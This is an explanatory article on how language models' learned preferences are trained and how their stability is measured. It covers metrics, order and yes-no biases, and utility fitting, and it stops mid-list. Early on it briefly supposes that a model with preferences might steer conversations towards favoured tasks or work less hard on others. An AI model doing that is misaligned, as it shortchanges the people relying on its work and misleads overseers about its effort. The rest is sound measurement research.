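# How stable the preferences that language models learn are, and how to measure it

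## What a stable preference is and how consistency is scored

A language model's preference is its disposition to choose or favour one option over another. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on examples and comparisons, so that it favours some answers, values and manners over others. A preference is stable to the extent that it persists when someone rewords the question, asks it in the middle of another task, or trains the model a little more.

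Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as dispositions because this leaves open whether a model is conscious or feels anything. They still think preferences matter a good deal. A model that favours some tasks may steer conversations towards them or work less hard on the rest. A model without stable preferences may be open to a Dutch book, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is similarly cautious, saying that models have preferences "in some sense" because they reliably pick certain options over others.

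A single answer is hardly evidence that a model reliably prefers one option, because a model that has to print A or B will print one of them regardless. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the probabilities that a model gives to the two letters and treats stability as a set of conditions on those probabilities, which the model's architecture doesn't guarantee. A model that is indifferent between the options, and doesn't favor whichever comes first, should give each letter a probability of one half.

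### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's stated preference is what it favours when asked directly, and its revealed preference is what an observer infers from its choices in concrete situations. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) measures the difference between the two. The study asks a model a general question about each of several pairs of competing principles, such as seeking the best average return and avoiding risk, and words each question in ten ways. The share of answers that favour a principle estimates the probability that the model favours it without context. The model's choices in a set of concrete scenarios then give the probability in context. A deviation occurs when the more probable principle is not the same in both. If a model endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten but acts on it in four scenarios out of ten, the gap is |0.4 − 0.9| = 0.5, and this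 is a deviation because the other principle is more probable in context.

Comparing a model's answer to a general question with its choice in a scenario measures consistency only if both are about the same thing, and it is not clear that they always are. One of Gu and colleagues' general questions is whether people put looks above financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between a plainer woman with a higher income and a very attractive one with a lower income. A model could answer "no" to the general question and still pick the attractive woman without contradicting itself, because the general question is about what the model believes of other people.

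Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that the scenarios are hypothetical and nothing happens to the model as a result of its choice. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. It seems to me an open question whether work is a stake for a model in the way money is for a person, but the design at least ties the choice to a consequence.

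Both designs usually force a choice, which hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. A forced choice between the same values would have produced a full ranking for every model, much of it based on very little preference.

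### How training produces a preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this as imitation of a target response, in which only the response counts towards the loss, the number that training reduces:

loss = −log P(target answer | prompt)

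If the model gives the target a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. SFT shows the model what to produce, but not which answers are worse. Comparisons provide that information.

To learn from comparisons, developers need a rule that links choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a score s, and the probability that A beats B is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the scores:

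P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

A reward model learns from human comparisons how to score answers. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe the standard two-stage procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit the reward model so that the answers people chose score higher than the answers they rejected. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which the language model generates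 answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the language model's weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For each comparison it measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference copy, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and feeds the difference into the Bradley-Terry curve:

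loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P_ref(better)) − log(P(worse) / P_ref(worse))])

Here σ is the logistic function and P_ref is the reference copy's probability. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce equally good models if the data are unlimited and both the reward model and the language model can represent the right solution. If either condition fails, the two methods can give different results, so training on the same comparisons may produce different preferences.

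With a small coefficient β, DPO can turn a moderate majority in the data into a near-certain choice in the model. Suppose that 70 per cent of comparisons favour A, the rest favour B, and the reference copy gives the two equal probability. The Bradley-Terry lead that fits a 70 per cent win rate is log(7/3), or 0.85. DPO divides that lead by β, so at β = 0.1 the exact optimum puts the odds of A at (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,800 to 1. At β = 0.2 the odds are 69 to 1. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum.

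Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from fresh answers. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and, as *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) explains, the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. The usual form also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward) / standard deviation

If six of eight answers to a prompt earn reward 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO pushes each of the six up with weight 0.58 and each of the two down with weight 1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) contrasts DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, with GRPO, which keeps sampling from the current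 model. A preference that is already firm therefore leaves too little variety in the samples for GRPO to learn from, but doesn't change DPO's data.

### What a preference can be stable against

A preference may rightly change when a relevant fact changes. Gu and colleagues include a scenario in which an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one other person, and a variant in which swerving would hit two. A model that swerves in only one of these cases may be applying a threshold, sensibly or not. Because the stakes differ, the change in its answer does not by itself show instability. A preference is unstable if it changes in response to a difference that should not matter, and someone has to decide which differences those are.

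The main candidates are these:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What instability looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw (resampling) | Prompt and model | A in six runs, B in four |
| Wording or order | The meaning of the question | A wins only when it comes first |
| Elicitation format, the kind of question | Options and model | A wins a forced choice, B gets the higher rating |
| Deployment context, the task in hand | The options on offer | A wins in a bare question, B in a news article |
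| Seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training | Data and training method | Two runs of one recipe favour different options |
| Further training | The starting model | Later examples on another subject reverse the choice |

A model that picks A in 60 per cent of runs, week after week, has a stable rate of choosing A even though its individual answers vary. Whether the rate or the individual answer matters depends on the use. A person who asks once gets a single answer, while a company that sends a million queries will get A about 60 per cent of the time.

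A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, because each holds fixed what another varies. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from three models before any fine-tuning. On survey questions about public issues, each model picked the first option at least 94.9 per cent of the time in every question set. Such a model would very likely give consistent answers under resampling and most rewordings, but reversing the options would change nearly every answer. Liu and colleagues do not interpret these outputs as value preferences, because the models had not yet learned the answer format.

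In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Rewording shifted its answers significantly in 3 of 30 tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did so in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce at the 5% significance level. Changing the deployment context, from a bare question to a Reddit post or a school essay, did so in 22 of 60. The three sets of tests are not quite comparable, but changes of context shifted the answers much more often than the other two changes.

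A model can pass a more demanding test of stability and still fail a simpler one. Before testing for context effects, Trhlik and colleagues excluded decisions that changed when the two options swapped places, roughly a fifth of trials, so a model could have a marked order effect and still look steady across contexts. Format needs a separate test, because Hung (2026) found, in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, that models' rankings of the same outcomes carried over poorly from one format to another. Liu and colleagues found that two models with the same measured preference can differ in how easily later pressure moves them, depending on what each learned at an earlier stage of training.

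People will also disagree about when deployment context should affect a model's answer. A change of framing should not change its answer about which country has the higher life expectancy. But if the question is which country has "cooler people", a writer might reasonably choose differently for a video script than for a newspaper. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate a change in the model's preference from a change in what it infers the user expects.

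### The measures

The choice rate is the share of trials in which the model picks a given option:

choice rate of A = trials with A / all valid trials

If a model chooses A in eight of ten runs of one prompt and B in the other two, its choice rate for A is 0.8. A model that refuses in ten of twenty runs and otherwise chooses A eight times and B twice also scores 0.8, because the rate excludes refusals. Reports should therefore give the number of invalid trials along with the rate.

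The share of the most frequent answer drops the identity of the option:

top share = largest count for any answer / all trials

Eight answers of A and two of B give a score of 0.8, and so do two of A and eight of B. With three options, counts of five, three and two give 0.5. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to factual questions, call it "decisional consistency", and point out that it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

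The agreement rate is the share of pairs of trials on the same question that give the same answer. With n trials, of which n(y) give answer y:

agreement rate = sum over y of n(y) × (n(y) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If a model chooses A eight times and B twice, 56 + 2 = 58 of the 90 ordered pairs of answers match, or 0.64. The choice rate for the same data is 0.8, so "80 per cent consistent" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

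The flip rate compares answers before and after a stated change of prompt or model:

flip rate = questions whose answer changes / all questions

If a new wording changes 6 answers out of 20, the flip rate is 0.30. Liu and colleagues use a narrower version, which takes only the questions where the model first gave the favoured group's answer and measures how often it switched to the opposing group's answer. If the model first gave the favoured group's answer to 12 of the 20 questions and switched to the opposing group's answer on 3 of those, their rate is 3/12, or 0.25.

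A flip rate also needs a baseline. If a model picks A with probability 0.8 on every question and is sampled once before a change and once after, the two answers will differ 32 per cent of the time even if the change has no effect. Liu and colleagues avoid this by recording the most probable option instead of sampling. However, this method doesn't distinguish an option with a probability of 51 per cent from one with 99 per cent until a small change reverses the weaker preference.

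Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, in bits:

entropy = −sum over y of p(y) × log₂ p(y)

A model that always answers A has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Splitting that 20% evenly between two answers raises the entropy to 0.92 bits, even though the top answer's share is still 80%.

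Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It compares the observed agreement between two sets of answers with the agreement that their overall habits would produce anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings, picks option 1 on 90 of them each time, and gives the same answer to 86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, a poor score despite 86 per cent agreement. For a model that always picks option 1, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), because chance alone would produce its perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to many raters. Wang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.57 for twenty models labelling the features of questions.

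### Decisiveness and consistency

Top share and entropy, taken on one prompt, measure decisiveness: how firmly the model chooses there. Consistency is choosing alike across prompts. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, give each a formula. With p as the choice rate of one option, they define:

decisiveness = average over prompts of the larger of p and 1 − p

order consistency = 1 − average of (highest p − lowest p) across the two orders

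A model that always picks the option listed first chooses option A with probability p = 1 when A is listed first and p = 0 when A is listed second. Its decisiveness is 1 and its order consistency is 0. A model with p = 0.55 in both orders has a decisiveness of 0.55 and an order consistency of 1. Averaging p over the two orders would give the first model 0.5 and make it look indifferent between the options.

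Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles, ten times per condition. All the leading models were fairly decisive. The order of the gambles had almost no effect on those built for reasoning but strongly influenced the conversational ones. The models also looked decisive compared with human subjects, but that comparison is limited because the human figure pools 360 people, who can split evenly as a group even when each is quite sure. The gambles also came from only three base pairs, and a model can choose consistently between gambles by calculating the expected payoff. That consistency may not carry over to questions with nothing to calculate.

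Many experimenters randomise the order of the options, which keeps a position habit from favouring one option but does not remove it from the data. Wang and colleagues go further and add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and coming first adds 1.5 to an option's score. The language model then picks A 88 per cent of the time when A comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. With the position term removed, it would pick A 62 per cent of the time, so it does prefer A, but position outweighs that preference in the half of the trials where A comes second.

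A model sometimes has to change its answer to be consistent. Ge and colleagues compare gambles framed as gains with gambles framed as losses, and score consistency as 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, averaged over prompts. A model that picks the same option 90 per cent of the time in both frames scores 0.2, and one that switches from 90 per cent to 10 per cent scores 1. This is probably because turning winnings into losses makes the better gamble the worse one, so a model that steadily prefers more money has to reverse its choice.

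## Repeating, rewording and reordering the same question

Many early surveys of language models' values assumed that rewording a question would barely change a model's answer. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions for four countries, reworded them and translated them, and the researchers checked the English versions by hand. They compared each model's answers across rewordings of one question, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Differing answers to related questions are the weakest evidence of inconsistency, since someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

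For the multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and measured how far these probabilities spread around their common centre. Their score, a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if a model goes from certain support to certain opposition. Unlike a flip rate, the score barely increases when the probability of "support" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, but it does increase when the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55.

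By this measure, the larger models were fairly consistent in all four comparisons. On rewordings and related questions, they were at least as consistent as the 165 people who took part. The models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3, for example, was about 60 per cent more consistent across related questions than the fine-tuned version. But a model that is always indifferent also has a divergence of zero, so this doesn't necessarily mean that base models have firmer values.

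### Personality questionnaires in 250 orders

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, came to a much gloomier conclusion. For their test, PERSIST, they gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and collected more than two million responses. One questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about traits such as openness and agreeableness, and the other, the Short Dark Triad, has 27 about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The model rates from 1 to 5 how well each statement, such as "Is talkative", applies to it. It receives the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so its earlier answers are part of its input. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the statements into 250 different orders and set the temperature to 0, so that almost all the variation would come from the order.

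Reordering alone produced large shifts in the trait scores. Larger models varied less, but even above 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 points. Only Llama 3.1 405B is that large, apart from models in a separate set of reasoning tests. Tosato and colleagues point out that larger models gave more extreme ratings, and ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Some of the drop in variation with model size may therefore come from the limits of the rating scale.

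A standard deviation of 0.3 is small for a single statement. A model that rates a statement 4 in 90 per cent of orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could show up as sudden changes in behaviour, but at 0.3 even three standard deviations are less than one step on the scale. The same spread in a Big Five trait score would be more worrying, because the score averages about nine ratings and several of them would have to move together to shift it that far.

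The order of the statements matters only because the model can see the conversation so far. To measure the effect of that conversation, Tosato and colleagues had models rate 100 rewordings of each statement, with and without the earlier turns. Including the earlier turns made ratings vary much more in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less in the four larger ones. Perhaps larger models use their earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, while the same answers make smaller models less consistent, but four models are too few to say much about size.

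Telling a model to play a character also affected how steady its ratings were. Ratings varied less when models played a Buddhist monk than when they played an ordinary assistant, and more when they played a character based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. PERSIST counts it as variation if a model rates a statement 4 in one order and 5 in another, but a model that could only answer yes or no would presumably say yes both times. The studies also differ in what they varied, since Moore and colleagues changed the question itself, whereas shuffling changes only the conversation before each statement.

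The two groups also used different standards for consistency. Moore and colleagues compared models with people, who are not perfectly consistent either. Tosato and colleagues want to know whether models are predictable enough for healthcare and education, and a model could be more consistent than most people without meeting that standard.

The subject matter may explain some of the rest. People argue about euthanasia at length in the kind of text that models learn from, but it is unclear what would make "Is talkative" true of a language model. Tosato and colleagues tested part of this explanation by rewriting the statements that only make sense for humans, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much as before, so the human wording was not the main source of the variation, although asking a model to rate itself at all might be.

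### Five stories and a guaranteed majority

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) used a different method to test eight models. The "authority stack" is Lee's name for a model's ranking of values, kinds of evidence and sources of information. In the part about values, each prompt sets two of ten values against each other, such as security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), and specifies a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model writes a concrete dilemma that fits these conditions and then chooses A or B. It does this five times for each set of conditions, writing a new story each time.

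Depending on the model, all five choices agreed in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases. With only two options, at least three of the five choices must agree, even if they are made at random. Lee's finding that this happened in 100 per cent of cases for every model is therefore no evidence for his conclusion that the models have genuine preferences. Requiring at least four to agree would have been a real test, since random choices would meet that threshold 37.5 per cent of the time.

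The figure for full agreement is well above chance, since five coin tosses all match only 6.25 per cent of the time. But very different models could produce it. A model that picked its favoured value with a probability of 0.9 in every story would make the same choice all five times in 59 per cent of stories. A model that had a fixed answer in 60 per cent of stories and chose at random in the rest would do so in 62.5 per cent. Lee's results seem closer to the second model, because agreement was nearly complete when the values were far apart, such as hedonism and universalism, and lowest for close pairs such as security and universalism.

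Lee also repeated some prompts word for word after three or four weeks, and 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the choices stayed the same. Lee concludes that the models are sensitive to how a story frames the dilemma and that random variation plays little part. The gap between the two sets of figures somewhat exaggerates the effect of framing, because two choices are more likely to match than five. If two runs of the same prompt match 91.7 per cent of the time and every case is equally noisy, five runs would all match about 80 per cent of the time. That is still well above 69.2 per cent, so the stories do seem to matter.

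The stories may differ in more than framing, since each is a new dilemma and may contain facts that ought to affect the choice. A model that chooses differently between stories may therefore still have a stable preference. Lee acknowledges that a model could also seem more consistent than it is, because it may write stories in which its usual preference looks more justified. Lee, who founded and runs the organisation behind the benchmark, has not released the scenario texts, so other researchers can't check how much the stories differ.

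### Ties and distorted preferences

PERSIST changes the order of the questions. More often, order effects involve the order of the options within one question. Such an effect may be harmless if the model has no preference and uses position to break the tie. It is a bigger problem if the model prefers one option but picks the other because of its position.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, try to tell these cases apart. They asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. Each pair appeared in both orders, at temperature 0, where the model almost always gives its most probable answer, and at temperature 1, where its answers vary. This yields three kinds of pair:

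| Kind of pair | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for A | A wins in both orders | A wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference for A | One position wins in both orders | A wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | One position wins in both orders | A and B win equally often |

Asking in both orders at temperature 0 shows that position decides the answer, but it can't distinguish a tie from a weak preference. Yin and colleagues give an example of how more randomness helps. Suppose a model values A at 5 and B at 5.1, and coming first is worth an extra 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first option. With random noise between −0.4 and +0.4, B wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second. Overall, B wins 62.5 per cent of the time, which reveals the preference.

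At temperature 0, each model chose based on position at least 98 per cent of the time in all twelve colour comparisons. Yin and colleagues then ran 600 trials per pair at temperature 1 and found a significant preference in eight of the twelve. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65 per cent of the time, although at temperature 0 it chose burgundy whenever burgundy came second. They also found a significant preference in five of twelve résumé pairs.

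Most of the preferences were weaker than this, with the favoured colour winning 54 to 65 per cent of trials. Yin and colleagues had selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, so their results show that position can override a real preference, but not how often this happens with ordinary pairs.

The method can also miss a preference when position has a very strong effect. Suppose that, in the Bradley-Terry model with a position term, A's score is 0.5 higher than B's but coming first adds 4. A wins 98.9 per cent of the time when it comes first and 2.9 per cent when it comes second, or 50.9 per cent overall. In 600 trials, this would almost certainly look like indifference. Something similar may have happened with the weakest résumés, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the second candidate practically every time even at temperature 1, so each résumé won about half the time.

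The models tended to pick the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two colours 98 per cent of the time in the best group and 21 per cent in the worst. For the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 91 and 2 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a reference point from its training, but they say this doesn't easily explain why two of the models sometimes favoured the middle of three options. Position also mattered much more than gender. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman at temperature 0, it picked the candidate in the favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time and the woman 54.8 per cent.

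*Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits a single ranking to many forced choices, gives a more charitable explanation of order effects. It interprets always picking "A" or always picking "B" as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. The main evidence is that averaging over both orders made it easier to predict choices that weren't used to fit the ranking. But averaging would also help if the model did prefer one option and position also biased its choice, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

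Order effects seem to be small in many recent models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7 per cent of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, 21 with the options in one order and 12 in the other. The average shift towards the first option was 2.1 percentage points. The main exception was gpt-5-mini, whose answers shifted by 23.3 points towards the last option in yes-or-no questions, but by 15.8 points towards the first when it restated its answer openly.

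### What lies behind a yes-no bias

Several things besides position can bias the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model says "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". It may lean towards the word "no", towards the answer listed last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 1.35 million trials.

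Huang first measured how much more often a model endorses a course of action when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. The result is −1 for a model that always says no and +1 for one that always says yes. Taking the measurement with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first splits the bias in two:

position pull = (bias with yes first − bias with no first) / 2

word pull = (bias with yes first + bias with no first) / 2

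Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 a bias towards the last option. To test whether the model also favoured rejecting proposals, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear bias towards either verdict, so its apparent tendency to reject proposals came from the answer words and their order.

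Several newer models have a different problem, a pull towards the affirmative verdict even when the labels are neutral. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes-no bias of only −0.08, which is not clearly different from zero, but with neutral labels its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest in the study. A yes-or-no question can't isolate this pull, because the word and the verdict always go together. An evaluator who only reversed the questions would rank GPT-5.6-Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

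Reasoning reduced the biases in some models, and moved Sonnet 4.5's by 0.70 towards zero. In PERSIST, however, it made the ratings vary more. Both findings can be right, because a model that writes out different reasons on different runs can reach different ratings without favouring any word or position. Tosato and colleagues ran their reasoning tests at temperature 0.6, which allows the reasons to differ between runs.

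Huang's results also bear on the question of ties. The biases were largest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and vanished where it had a firm view. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

P(endorse) = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance, m is the strength of the bias, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. Huang estimates θ from separate ratings of the two courses of action. The sign before m depends on which version of the question the model gets. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action with a probability of 0.73 in one version and 0.27 in the other. At θ = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, although the bias is just as strong.

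A small measured bias may therefore mean only that the questions were easy for the model. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had biases near zero. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas that Huang used for the main comparison, so its answers could easily have shifted, but they did not. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the fitted curve, its low score comes from two sizeable biases in opposite directions.

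Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words, and two other models, from different companies, classified the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of them, and in 97.5 per cent both found a clear decision. These decisions also matched the models' ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Models evidently give clear decisions on specific cases even without a forced choice. By contrast, Mahajan and colleagues recorded many neutral answers. The questions may explain the difference, since a dilemma asks what to do in one situation, while a comparison of two values leaves the situation open. Huang also didn't offer the models a neutral option.

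## Fitting one utility function to thousands of choices

A model can make the same choices however the questions are worded and still have preferences that no ranking can reproduce. Suppose it always chooses a horse over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle and a bicycle over a horse. Transitive preferences never form a cycle like this. If they are also complete, meaning that for every pair the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, a utility function can represent them. The function gives each outcome a number, and the model chooses the outcome with the higher number.

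*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, is the strongest published case that language models have preferences of this kind. The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and had 23 models choose between them in pairs. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, and pooled them, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

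Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about 20 times each. By default, *Utility Engineering* uses 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 here. The first batch is random, except that every outcome appears equally often. The researchers fit utilities to the answers, then add pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit again. They favor close pairs because a pair with a predictable answer, such as less poverty or an asteroid impact, would add very little information. For the same number of questions, this procedure gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

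Later studies using the method rely less on selected pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios ten times. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) sets aside 5 per cent of pairs for testing before selecting any of the others, so the selection procedure doesn't make the test easier or harder.

### The Thurstonian model

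To turn choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. An outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On each occasion, the outcome with the higher utility wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It is 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at one. The formula behaves much like the Bradley-Terry model, except that each outcome has its own variance. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model chooses x 92 per cent of the time. Raising only x's standard deviation to 2 lowers this to 69 per cent.

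A small example is easier to fit by hand if every outcome has a standard deviation of 1, which *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also assumes. Suppose a model chooses a New York apartment over a horse in 16 of 20 answers, and the horse over a kayak in 14 of 20. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.80 and Φ(0.52) = 0.70, multiplying 0.84 and 0.52 by the combined standard deviation, √2, gives utility gaps of 1.19 and 0.74. Only the gaps matter, so we can set the kayak's utility to 0, which gives the horse 0.74 and the apartment 1.93.

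These utilities also predict the choice between the apartment and the kayak, the pair that the calculation didn't use. The apartment's utility is 1.93 higher, and Φ(1.93/√2) is 0.91, so the model should choose the apartment about 18 times in 20. If it does, one set of utilities explains all three pairs.

Now suppose that the kayak beats the apartment in 14 of 20 answers, which makes the choices circular. The utilities that make the observed answers most probable put the apartment slightly ahead of the kayak and the kayak slightly ahead of the horse. They predict that the apartment beats the horse 57 per cent of the time, the horse beats the kayak 47 per cent of the time, and the apartment beats the kayak 53 per cent of the time. The fit makes the model look almost indifferent among the three, and in two of the three pairs the predicted favourite is the option the model chose less often.

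If each of the three outcomes also had its own variance, the fit would have more adjustable numbers than observations. It still couldn't reproduce a cycle, but it could match many other results exactly, so a good fit would mean little. With 500 outcomes, the fit has about 1,000 adjustable numbers and 9,000 pairs, which makes a good fit much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues also measure accuracy on pairs they left out of the fit, counting a prediction as correct if the predicted outcome is the one the model chose more often.

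### How the results change with scale

The results improved on every measure as models became more capable. *Utility Engineering* compares GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (share of answers for the favoured outcome) | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on pairs left out of the fit | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

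Random answers have an average confidence above 50 per cent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The more common side comes up in 58.8 per cent of tosses on average, so a score near 59 per cent on this measure means no preference.

Across models, the accuracy of the fit had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. "Scale" in this study therefore mostly means exam performance. Bigger models and better-trained models both tend to do better on the exam, so the correlation can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

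To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the model's choices between them formed a cycle. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices should form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The table's figures are harder to interpret. If they are base-10 logarithms, they correspond to about 33 per cent for random answers and 2.5 per cent for GPT-4o. If they are natural logarithms, they correspond to 62 and 20 per cent, and 62 per cent is far too high for random choices. Even 33 per cent is higher than expected, so the calculation probably involves something more than three independent choices. GPT-4o's rate is above 1 per cent with either base.

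A cycle rate below 1 per cent is impressive, but it depends partly on which outcomes are compared. If a model follows its ranking with the same probability p in every pair, the chance that three outcomes form a cycle is p(1 − p). That is 25 per cent at p = 0.5, 9 per cent at p = 0.9, and below 1 per cent only when p reaches about 0.99. Real models can reach that rate with much less certainty on some pairs, because they are more consistent on others. If a model picks a kayak over a horse half the time but always prefers $500,000 to either, those three outcomes cannot form a cycle. A list that contains both asteroid impacts and kayaks has many such easy comparisons, so 500 gifts of similar value would be a harder test.

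Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities work as quantities. A model with consistent utilities should value a 50 per cent chance of $100 halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. Models with higher exam scores had a smaller average error from this expected value, with a correlation of −0.87. When the question described an uncertain event without giving probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, the correlation was −0.68. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities partly predict free-text answers too.

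### The robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurement with several changes that shouldn't affect a preference:

- They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They changed capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They reworded the question, for example as "Which option do you prefer?"
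- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue, or 1 and 2.
- They put the question after a long software task with code and an issue to fix.
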